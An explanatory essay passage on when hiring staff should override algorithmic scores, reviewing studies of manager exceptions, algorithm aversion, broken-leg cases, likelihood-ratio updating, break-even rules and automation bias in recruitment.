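Suppose a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for three jobs, and hires two greens and a yellow. She has passed over three greens for the yellow, which counts as three exceptions. The most she could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and one yellow, so her exception rate is 3/19, or 16 per cent. Dividing by the maximum prevents a manager from seeming to overrule the score often merely because she had few green applicants.

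The average exception rate was 22 per cent, and it varied a good deal between managers. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location whose applicants had a similar mix of colours, allowing for local unemployment and other conditions. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. A firm whose managers all had a low exception rate (the 10th percentile) would keep its hires about 15 per cent longer than one whose managers all had a high rate (the 90th), or roughly two weeks on a stay of 99 days. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers overruled the test only when they knew something useful.

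Exceptions also reduced the benefit of introducing the test. Hires stayed in the job about 26 per cent longer after the test was introduced at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9 per cent longer where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

A manager might still have been right about the particular people she passed over. Hoffman and colleagues could check this for those the firm hired in a later month. Greens who were initially passed over stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The result was clearer when reds were hired first. Greens passed over for them stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds, and yellows about 12 per cent longer. The check excludes applicants the firm never hired.

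The people hired by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive, so these managers do not seem to have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers. This comparison uses output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data rule out all but a tiny gain.

### How far the result goes

The records show who was hired but not who was offered a job. If every green applicant turned Tarn down and it then hired a yellow, that would look like an override even though nobody had overruled the score. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held. Some managers may still have had more trouble than others getting green applicants to accept.

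The study didn't randomly assign managers more or less freedom to make exceptions, so those who made many may have differed from the others in ways that the records don't show. Poor supervision is an unlikely explanation, since these HR managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Every firm allowed exceptions, so the study can't show what would happen if a firm banned them. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a ban could demoralise managers and waste the knowledge of those who judge well.

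The type of job also matters. Each worker did one simple task alone, so recruiters had little reason to look for someone who would fit into a team. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled and complex work. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals added information that was missing from CVs and numerical measures.

Hoffman adds in *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview with the economic consultancy Analysis Group, that the pattern varied among managers. The study is therefore good evidence that managers at these firms overruled the test too often on average, but weak evidence that any particular override was a mistake.

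### Why people overrule good advice

Algorithm aversion can develop quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as university admissions officers and predict how well real MBA students had done from their application data. A statistical model did the same task, and its forecasts correlated with the students' results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned how far off each one was. Others got the same feedback on their own forecasts, on both, or on neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

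In five studies, two of them about airline passengers, 741 people watched both a model and a human make forecasts. Although 83 per cent of them saw the model do better, as a group they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform, because they had seen it make mistakes. Seeing those mistakes consistently lowered their confidence in the model, whereas seeing the human make larger ones did not consistently lower their confidence in the human.

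Recruiters are especially likely to underrate their software because they see the recommended people who leave but not the rejected ones who would also have left. If they react as the people in these experiments did, a few memorable failures could lead them to trust their own judgement instead, even if it has been less accurate.

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told participants that a model's predictions of school students' test results were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When participants had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points.

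The size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. In a second experiment, 47 per cent of participants chose a model they could not change, while 71 per cent chose one they could adjust by 10 points and 68 per cent chose one they could adjust by only 2. Those who could make adjustments also made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model, not because they were better forecasters. Recruiters might therefore use a good score more if employers let them make small corrections, though the participants were students and online workers, not recruiters.

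Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, doubt that aversion is the normal reaction. They argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and point to how widely people rely on software to plan trips, pick films and find partners. This conflicts less than it seems to with the 2015 experiments, in which most people who knew nothing about the model's performance also chose to rely on it, and aversion appeared after people had seen its errors.

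### What recruiters say and what they do

Two experiments with professional recruiters suggest that their stated preferences poorly predict how they will use a recommendation. In *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm*, Oberst, De Quintana and colleagues (2020) gave 135 recruitment professionals 20 choices between candidates for a job as a pharmacologist. Each candidate came with an algorithm's score and a co-worker's recommendation. Participants gave more weight to the co-worker, and were willing to accept a lower score if the co-worker's recommendation was as strong as possible. However, the candidates were fictitious and the choices had no real consequences.

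In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) measured both attitudes and choices. They showed 694 French professionals involved in recruitment an advertisement for an HR manager and two CVs, one of which clearly fitted the job better. Some participants saw no recommendation. Others saw a recommendation for either the better or the weaker candidate, attributed to either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm.

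Participants rated the human expert as more trustworthy than the algorithm, even when the advice was wrong. Their choices didn't match:

| Advice received | Ranked the weaker candidate first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice from the human expert | 40% |
| Wrong advice from the algorithm | 55.4% |

Participants trusted the algorithm less, but its bad advice had the greater effect. More than a third chose the weaker candidate with no advice, so the algorithm did not cause every wrong choice in the last row. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that some participants may have assumed that the software had detected something they had missed. Good advice from the algorithm did not significantly widen the gap between the scores that participants gave the two CVs.

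Participants in this experiment had not seen the algorithm succeed or fail before, unlike many of those in the aversion studies. An employer can't conclude from a staff survey that recruiters who distrust the software will overrule it, or that those who overrule it do so in the right cases.

### Objections to the formula

Every comparison here measures how well recruiters and formulas predict the recorded outcome, which may be narrow or biased. If Tarn's supervisors give high ratings to people like themselves, a formula that predicts those ratings will favour the same people, and a recruiter who resists the bias will look like a poor judge.

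This objection is a good reason to question the target, but a weaker reason for recruiters to combine information in their heads. If Tarn values something an interviewer can assess, such as patience with customers, the interviewer's rating can go into the formula. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which Wittman predicted the recovery of patients who received electroshock treatment for schizophrenia. Wittman used a scale of 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. Among patients whose illness went into remission, the scale was right for 90 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the psychiatric staff's overall predictions. However, if Tarn wants something it has never recorded, none of these studies can show that its recruiters are bad at finding it.

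Employers also worry that a formula will go out of date or won't suit their staff. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main parts of a job such as management have changed little over decades, and that a formula with inaccurate weights still works well as long as each fact is related to job performance in the same direction as before. That may be too optimistic for newer software. The retention models from three Mexican employers, described earlier, ranked staff at the other two employers no better than chance. But nobody tested whether a recruiter who moved between those employers would have done better.

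A small employer with too few past hires to build a formula can take weights from published research, or ask several experienced people to agree on them in advance. Tarn could put its marks for a structured interview, a work sample and a job knowledge test on the same scale and average them. Grove and Meehl cite a good deal of evidence that equal weights work remarkably well.

Grove and Meehl argue that statistics about groups are relevant to individuals, though many professionals feel otherwise. They give the example of a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds. Few patients would be satisfied if the surgeon replied that percentages didn't matter because each patient is unique. A formula fails when it lacks a rare, decisive fact about the person, which psychologists call a broken-leg case, but most overrides don't rest on such facts.

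Recruiters may accept all this and still believe they are better than the average expert. Some probably are, given Hoffman's remark that the pattern varied between managers. Grove and Meehl answer that nobody is entitled to assume this without a record of their own predictions and the outcomes.

The most important objection for current HR software is that many products are not formulas in Meehl's sense. The formulas in these studies combined facts that had a known or plausible link to the outcome, and the firms in Hoffman's study used a test built on data about later performance. A match percentage or a score written by a language model may never have been compared with anyone's performance. At Tarn, the evidence supports a recruiter who sticks to a validated test score, but it gives her no reason to defer to an 82 per cent match that only counts the skills on Pike's CV.

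## When should context override a recommendation?

A reviewer has good reason to override a well-tested score when she has information that the system lacks and that would change the prediction. Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book. Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, academic subject and introversion to predict a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, nobody should stick to that prediction.

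A broken leg is a strong reason to override an equation's prediction that a professor will go to the cinema, because a doctor can establish the break beyond doubt, it almost rules out the trip, and the equation doesn't include it. The equation also leaves out how tired the professor looked at lunch, but that is a weaker reason because people may disagree about it and a tired professor may still go. The "golden rule" in Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* favours formulas when both sides use the same evidence, but here the doctor has evidence that the equation lacks.

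### Four tests for a fact

Suppose Tarn Insurance's software gives an applicant, Ruth Bell, a 0.30 probability of staying a year, mainly because her last three jobs were short. The recruiter then learns that each one ended when the employer closed the site.

She should first check that this is true, because Bell has an obvious motive to say that a site closed rather than that she walked out. Closures leave records and a former employer can confirm the dates, but an impression that Bell "seems settled now" can't be checked this way.

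The fact must also be relevant to what the software predicts. The closures explain why Bell left her jobs, so they bear on how long she is likely to stay in the next one. They would hardly matter if the software predicted how many claims she would process in a day. The recruiter may also learn that Bell runs marathons. The software lacks this fact, but the recruiter has no evidence that runners stay longer in insurance jobs.

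The score may already account for the fact that seems to justify an override. If Tarn's application form asks why each job ended and the software uses the answers, the score of 0.30 already allows for the closures. The recruiter can ask the vendor for a list of inputs, or change the answer in a test application and see whether the score changes. If a language model reads the whole CV, she would need to compare several runs with and without the line about closures, because scores vary from run to run.

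Finally, she should be willing to apply the same reasoning to every candidate. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Dawes tested this on his psychology colleagues at Oregon. The department had decided to reject graduate applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cutoff. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only the applicants above the cutoff, but he secretly added any below it who seemed to have a strength that their grades and scores didn't reflect.

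His colleagues didn't notice, and rated none of the added applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cutoff with a particular strength, another above it had a comparable one. The strengths were real, but they seemed to justify an exception only when nobody compared them with other applicants' strengths.

If the recruiter overrides Bell's low score because of the closures, she should find out who else lost jobs in the same way. Otherwise the exceptions will go to people whose CVs she happened to read closely, or whom she already liked. Tarn could ask every low-scoring applicant with several short jobs why they left them. If closures are common, Tarn should add the reason for leaving to the software's data, so that the recruiter no longer needs to make exceptions for closures.

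### Updating the score

Suppose Tarn has records of 100 earlier hires who scored 0.30 because of short jobs, and has checked why those jobs ended.

| Why the earlier jobs ended | Stayed a year | Left | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sites closed | 12 | 7 | 63% |
| Other reasons | 18 | 63 | 22% |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the outcome will occur than if it won't. Closures appear in the histories of 12 of the 30 stayers (40 per cent) and 7 of the 70 leavers (10 per cent), so the ratio is 4. The recruiter can use it to update any calibrated probability:

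1. A probability of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43.
2. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 0.43 × 4 = 1.71.
3. Converting back gives 1.71/(1 + 1.71) = 0.63, the same as the 12 out of 19 in the table.

Suppose the recruiter knows nothing about the closures but has a good feeling about Bell after a phone call. If she has this feeling for 60 per cent of the people who stay and 50 per cent of those who leave, the ratio is 1.2, and the probability rises only from 0.30 to 0.34. Even three independent signs of that strength would raise it only to 0.43, and three impressions from one phone call are not independent.

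Few employers have a table like this, so the recruiter must usually estimate the ratio. She can imagine ten people with Bell's score who would stay and ten who would leave, and ask how many in each group would have lost their jobs through closures. If she is unsure, she can try several values. A ratio of 2 gives 0.46 and a ratio of 6 gives 0.72, so whether Bell passes a threshold of 0.5 depends on the estimate.

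The ratio also depends on whether the recruiter checks the fact. Suppose she relies on what applicants tell her, and another seven of the 70 leavers falsely claim that their sites closed. Then 12 stayers and 14 leavers make the claim, so only 46 per cent of those 26 applicants stay.

An explanation can lower a score as well as raise it. If Bell says she resigned from all three jobs out of boredom, her probability should fall to 0.22 (second row of the table). A recruiter who asks for explanations but only raises scores will be too optimistic about the group as a whole.

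The ratio must describe people with the same information in the system, not applicants in general. Suppose stayers are 1.5 times as likely as leavers to live near the office, and the software already uses distance. A recruiter who notices that Bell lives nearby and multiplies Bell's odds of staying by 1.5 would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.39, counting the address twice. Among people with the same address and score, living nearby doesn't distinguish stayers from leavers, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.30.

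How much a fact matters can also depend on what the system used to calculate the score. The closures are important in Bell's case because the software lowered her score for short jobs. They would matter much less for someone who had spent ten years at a site before it closed. The recruiter can check her estimate by asking what score Bell would get with longer jobs and everything else unchanged. If that score is 0.65, her estimate of 0.63 is plausible. An estimate of 0.80 would probably give the closures too much weight, since they explain only the short jobs.

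The same arithmetic works for resignation forecasts. Colin Marsh, the claims handler in Tarn's "high risk" band, has about a 0.30 probability of leaving. If he has just bought a house near the office, and his manager thinks this is half as common among leavers as among stayers, the ratio is 0.5 and his risk falls to 0.18. If he has accepted a place on a full-time course starting in September, he is very likely to leave, and his manager can conclude that without the calculation.

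### Adding the costs

A new probability justifies a new decision only if it crosses the relevant threshold. Suppose it costs Tarn £6,000 to hire someone who leaves within a year, and £4,000 to pass over someone who would have stayed. If p is the probability of staying, hiring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × £6,000, and passing the person over has an expected cost of p × £4,000. Hiring is cheaper when:

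p > cost of a bad hire ÷ (cost of a bad hire + cost of a missed good one)

Tarn's threshold is therefore 6,000/10,000 = 0.6. At 0.63, hiring Bell has an expected cost of £2,220, compared with £2,520 for passing her over, so the closures narrowly justify hiring her. At 0.34, hiring her has an expected cost of £3,960, compared with £1,360 for passing her over, so the good feeling falls far short of justifying it.

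Interviews need a different threshold from hiring because a wasted interview costs much less than a bad hire. If a wasted interview costs £100 and failing to interview a good applicant costs £400, the threshold is 0.2. Bell, with a score of 0.30, should then get an interview even without new evidence. When staff seem to disagree with a score, they are sometimes objecting to a threshold set for a different decision.

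The further a score is from the threshold, the stronger the evidence has to be. With a threshold of 0.5, the ratios are:

| Score | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 9 |

A recruiter's good feeling about a candidate could tip the decision at a score of 0.45, where the two options are almost equally good. To override a score of 0.10, the recruiter needs a fact that the score doesn't account for and that is nearly decisive on its own.

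These thresholds apply only when there is room for everyone who passes. Tarn has only ten jobs, and its recruiter has time for 60 CVs. A probability of 0.63 would put Bell next to Joan Pike, who ranks 140th with 0.62. If the 60th applicant has a score of 0.75, Bell would need evidence with a ratio of 7 to match that score. The recruiter can be right that the software underestimates Bell and still have no reason to move her ahead of 80 other people.

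### The break-even rule

The same reasoning gives a test for a reviewer's overrides as a whole. Suppose there are two options, such as recommend and reject, and both kinds of error cost the same. Every override of a wrong recommendation adds one correct decision, and every override of a right one removes one. If w is the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong, then:

change in correct decisions = number of overrides × (2w − 1)

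This is positive only if w is above one half. Suppose a system assesses 300 of 400 applicants correctly, or 75 per cent, and a recruiter overrides it 40 times.

| Overridden recommendations that were wrong | Correct decisions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| 10 of 40 (25%) | 280 |
| 20 of 40 (50%) | 300 |
| 24 of 40 (60%) | 308 |
| 30 of 40 (75%) | 320 |

If she picked the 40 cases at random, about a quarter of those recommendations would be wrong, and she would end up with 20 fewer correct decisions. To break even, she has to choose cases in which the system is wrong half the time, twice its average error rate. In the third row, she improves the result even though she catches only 24 of the system's 100 mistakes.

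The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for an HR reviewer to improve on it by overriding its recommendations. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, she needs to find cases where it is wrong five times as often as average. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, one and a quarter times as often is enough.

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the break-even share differs between adding and removing applicants. With Tarn's interview threshold of 0.2, adding a rejected applicant to the interview list is worthwhile if she has more than a one in five chance of staying, while dropping a recommended applicant is worthwhile only if he has more than a four in five chance of leaving. Recruiters should therefore be much freer to add people than to remove them at this stage.

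People who know a formula's answer and try to improve on it have often done worse than the formula alone. Dawes and colleagues describe a study in which participants guessed which baseball players had won an annual award. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 per cent of the time. Participants averaged fewer than the 14 correct answers they would have got by always following this rule. Those who knew more about baseball did worse than the others, apparently because they used the rule less often. In an earlier study, experts had a simple rule for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis in personality test results, but their judgements were also less valid than the rule's results.

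Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested this in only a few settings, but the results fit what happened at the 15 firms that used a traffic-light test, where managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A recruiter's strong sense that a case is exceptional is therefore poor evidence that it is. She would need a record of her overrides and their outcomes to find out whether they improve decisions at least as often as they worsen them.

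### Experts who did find the errors

Experts are more likely to outperform a scoring system when they have information the system lacks. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which an intensive care doctor, who had examined the patients as well as read their test results, predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. But a later version of the system outperformed such judgements in predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

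*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied people overriding a system in their daily work. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. For some of the highest-scoring cases, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

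The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software sometimes displayed the wrong score. Most errors were small, but they let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the score staff saw with the one they should have seen. The data before and after the software's introduction cover 11,802 calls in which staff had a real choice.

Staff often made the right correction. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The visiting social workers then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. This suggests staff were responding to real signs of risk.

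Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the software labelled "mandatory" and 57 per cent of those it labelled that way by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff heard the call themselves, could look up the original records, and had learned to do the job before the software arrived. Similarly, a recruiter needs to open the CV to have a chance of noticing that the software has misread a date. However, the study measures errors against the score the software should have produced, so it shows that staff could make up for missing data, but not whether they could improve on the software when it worked properly.

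*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that advisers at Georgia State University used outside knowledge. The university took part in a randomised trial of a programme that combined software alerts about struggling students and frequent meetings with specially trained advisers. Students in the programme got better grades and were more likely to graduate than students with ordinary advisers. The trial tested the whole programme, so the results don't show how much the advisers' judgement contributed.

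To test whether advisers used information beyond the university's records, Schechtman and colleagues paired students with nearly identical records, then repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions at random within pairs in the data. If an adviser's decision to correct one student's timetable reflected only those records, swapping it to the other student should not change how well the actions matched later results. For five of the 20 types of action, the real pattern matched later grades or enrolment more closely than chance would explain. Those five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, the basis for an estimate that two-thirds were potentially "expertly targeted".

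The two-thirds figure is easy to overinterpret because it counts every action of those five types, including any that an adviser took as a matter of routine. Schechtman and colleagues also prove that data of this kind can't establish expertise on their own. For instance, students who ask for help with next term's timetable probably already plan to return, so the adviser may have little to do with the link between timetable advice and enrolment.

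The advisers' notes are more convincing evidence of what kind of knowledge they used. One student was struggling in a maths course and wanted to take it in the summer instead. The adviser agreed, partly because the student had already taken two summer courses. Another simply wanted a "break" from maths, but the adviser urged them to take the course because they needed the credits. In both cases, the adviser checked the student's wishes against a fact about their progress.

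Both groups worked under different conditions from a typical recruiter. Each adviser in the programme had about 150 students and met them repeatedly. The advisers were also choosing how to help people, so an unnecessary appointment did little harm. A recruiter with 400 applications may never speak to most of the applicants, and moving one person up the list moves someone else down.

### Other reasons to set a score aside

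In a broken-leg case, the system works as intended but lacks a fact. A reviewer may also find that the score rests on wrong or missing data. The software may have read a CV's two columns as one and lost five years of experience, or attached another applicant's test results. The reviewer should correct the data and run the system again where possible. If she instead guesses how far to raise the score, she may make a second error, and other applicants whose CVs have the same layout will keep their faulty scores.

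A score may be unreliable if the person or the job is unlike the cases in the training data. Tarn's software was trained on claims handlers who worked in an office, so it may predict poorly for a new job done entirely from home, or for an applicant who has spent 15 years in the army. It will still produce a score, but that score may be no more useful than the Mexican retention models' scores were for another employer's staff. However, the fact that a score of 0.30 is unreliable isn't evidence that the right score is 0.70. The recruiter should start again from the base rate for similar jobs, if she knows it, and look for other evidence, such as a work sample.

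The score may also predict something other than what the employer wants. If Tarn needs someone for a six-month project, the chance that Bell will stay a year is largely irrelevant, and the recruiter can ignore the score without disputing it. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about the hotline, where staff might trust the estimate of risk but also have to consider recent investigations and available resources. Because this reason applies to every candidate for the job, Tarn should decide whether staying a year matters before anyone looks at names. A recruiter who decides it doesn't matter only after her favourite gets a low score is probably rationalising.

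Disability raises a different problem, because a score may reflect conditions that the employer could change. Suppose an applicant with a hand tremor does badly on a timed computer game, but would use voice software in the job. The game measures how he would perform without the equipment he would have at work. Tarn should offer him a suitable version of the test or another way to show the same ability, which is fairer and more informative than guessing how many points to add. Treating candidates alike here means offering an adjustment to anyone who needs one. In many countries, the law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments.

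Schechtman and colleagues give a similar example from advising. A student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk far, so the adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together. A forecast based on the student's records would not have included the condition or the solution. The adviser changed the student's circumstances, and a manager can do the same for an employee whose performance forecast is poor because of an obstacle at work.

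### Choosing one's colleagues

All these reasons concern whether the score is a good guide to what the employer wants. *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* (Bhargava and Assadi, 2023) argues that people have reason to choose their colleagues themselves even if software would predict performance better. Bhargava writes in *The value of human choice in HR decisions* (2023) that this isn't because our gut instincts are far superior, since "often they're not".

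Bhargava and Assadi draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of why choices matter. Making a choice yourself may get you a better result, which is its instrumental value. It can also have representative value, because the result means something different when it reflects your judgement. A present you choose for your partner has this value even though your partner could probably choose something more suitable. A choice can also have symbolic value by showing that others regard you as competent to make it. An adult would find it demeaning if a sleep specialist set his bedtime, even if he slept better. Bhargava and Assadi think a team loses some representative and symbolic value if software decides whom it will work with.

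Other writers value human hiring for different reasons. *AI recruitment algorithms and the dehumanization problem* discusses HR professionals' worry that such software dehumanises hiring, and focuses on harm to the relationship between employer and employee. *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments* starts from the applicant's interest in presenting her own identity, experience and aspirations. It argues that some attributes depend so much on context that the applicant and the employer need to discuss what those attributes mean.

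An obvious objection is that most employees never take part in hiring and don't seem to feel demeaned. Bhargava and Assadi reply that the symbolic value of choosing depends on the norms of a workplace or industry, and is weaker where staff don't expect to choose. They also accept that accuracy can matter more, for example when an airline selects pilots. And some people would rather not choose. If a friend applies for a job on your team, you may prefer a procedure that doesn't depend on how you weigh loyalty against merit.

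The argument is also weaker for an HR officer who will never work with the person hired. Bhargava and Assadi reply that HR staff belong to the organisation too, and that future teammates often take part in final interviews. The second reply is stronger, but it supports letting the team choose rather than letting HR override the score.

A harder problem is that the person choosing benefits from the choice, while the rejected applicant loses out. Bhargava and Assadi themselves cite Rivera (2012), who found that people hiring for elite professional firms often looked for applicants with hobbies and backgrounds similar to their own. A choice that expresses the team's tastes may express that same preference for similar people.

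Bhargava and Assadi acknowledge that the argument doesn't justify case-by-case overrides either. *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* suggests instead that a firm that cares mainly about performance could let an algorithm do the first screening and leave the final choice to a member of the organisation. Tarn could use its software and tests to find 20 strong applicants for the ten jobs, then let the claims team choose among those with similar scores. A small gap in scores is weak evidence of who will do better, so the team could have a real choice with little loss of accuracy.

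## Why do reviewers accept wrong recommendations?

Reviewers accept wrong recommendations mainly because checking takes effort and the software has already supplied an answer. They can do this even when they don't trust the software much. This tendency is called automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error.

### Following bad advice and missing what the software missed

A commission error means acting on wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Tarn's recruiter makes one if a job needs a driving licence and she invites an applicant the software recommends, although his CV says he doesn't drive. An omission error means failing to notice a problem because the software didn't flag it. If Tarn's software usually warns about gaps in employment but misses a two-year gap, a recruiter who relies on the warnings may miss it too, though she would have seen it without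 the software.

Much of the early research concerned aviation. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

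The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. HR software could likewise improve decisions on average while making staff worse at catching its mistakes.

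Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found automation bias in both novices and experts. They gave attention a central role in explaining it, since people with several tasks tend to neglect the one a machine seems to be handling. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that the bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and examine cases involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defence.

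Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected signals that had not been there. A recruiter who says that the CV supported the software's recommendation may also be sincerely mistaken, so her account is weak evidence that she checked the recommendation against the CV.

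### Better advice and less effort

The more accurate the software is, the less a reviewer gains by reading an application closely. Dell’Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, puts this into a simple model. A recruiter gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can accept the software's answer at no cost, or check the application at a cost C, and checking always reveals the right answer. If p is the probability that the candidate is good, given what the software shows, she checks only when:

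C < p < 1 − C

More accurate software can lead to worse decisions when checking its answers takes effort. Suppose a recruiter values a right decision at 1 and a wrong one at 0, and the effort of checking takes away 0.2, leaving her with 0.8. If each of the software's answers is 75 per cent likely to be right, she does better by checking them all, and she makes no mistakes. If each is 85 per cent likely to be right, she does better by accepting them all unchecked, and she is right 85 per cent of the time.

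The argument that better software can make decisions worse depends heavily on the assumption that a recruiter who checks carefully is always right. If she were right only 80 per cent of the time, she would do better to accept everything from the 85 per cent system than to check everything from the 75 per cent one. Dell'Acqua made the assumption to simplify the mathematics and argues, correctly, that the tension between accuracy and effort remains without it. But better software makes decisions worse only if the effort it discourages would have improved them more than the software's extra accuracy does. The assumption also produces the odd result that distrusting the software never does any harm, because in the model distrust can only lead to more checking.

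Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelance platform at an average of about $40 an hour. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

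The recruiters were randomly divided into four groups. One group got no advice, and the other three got advice that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent, or almost always. Recruiters knew how accurate their advice was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the other 32 counted. The table combines the average for recruiters without advice with the estimated effect of each kind of advice. It excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

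| Accuracy of the advice | Followed the advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 per cent advice spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the others, a large and statistically clear difference. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. They led the group with 85 per cent advice by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also took account of recruiters' confidence, they led by about 0.2 points, which is borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The two groups did not differ significantly on a second measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to see more of an application.

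The recruiters also didn't accept every recommendation. Those with the 85 per cent advice were right only 74 per cent of the time, when always following it would have made them right about 85 per cent of the time. Those with almost perfect advice rejected it in about 15 per cent of cases, and were nearly always wrong to do so. Recruiters can therefore put in less effort and still overrule too much good advice, as research on algorithm aversion would predict.

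The 75 per cent advice seemed to help experienced recruiters more, raising their accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the less experienced. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference may be chance. An employer who bought worse software because of this study would be relying on a small and uncertain effect.

### Four minutes for five CVs

Time pressure is another reason reviewers accept recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave people four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. This allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, which the researchers considered realistic. They analysed 1,526 rounds completed by 528 people in the United States, recruited online.

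The CVs were for 16 occupations. Eight were high-status jobs that paid at least $110,000 a year, such as construction manager, and eight were low-status jobs that paid $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper. Each round had one clearly unqualified candidate and four qualified ones, two of them white men and two black, Asian or Hispanic men. The qualified candidates' names and membership of groups such as an "Asian Student Union" indicated their race.

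Wilson and colleagues meant the four qualified candidates to be equally good. They had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each occupation, asked 40 other people to rate them, and used the four with the most similar ratings. According to their appendix, small differences in quality may remain.

Participants had no advice in the first round. In the other three, a green tick or a red cross next to each CV showed what the software supposedly recommended. One of these rounds had neutral advice, one had moderately biased advice and one had severely biased advice. The researchers based the moderate bias on the preferences of three real language models they had tested on matching CVs to jobs. In the severely biased round, the software recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

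Wilson and colleagues excluded rounds in which the participant chose the unqualified candidate, so in every remaining round the participant chose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that the participant chose both white candidates.

| Software's advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
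| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the software's advice was moderately biased, participants' choices matched that bias almost exactly. In high-status jobs, for example, the software favoured white candidates 74 per cent of the time and participants did so 75 per cent of the time. Participants resisted severe bias slightly but still mostly followed it.

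Without advice, each of the four qualified candidates for a high-status job had about a 75 per cent chance of an interview. When the software severely favoured white candidates, the chance rose to 95 per cent for qualified white candidates and fell to 55 per cent for the other qualified candidates. White candidates therefore did not get 90 per cent of the interviews, but the gap between people with the same qualifications was still large.

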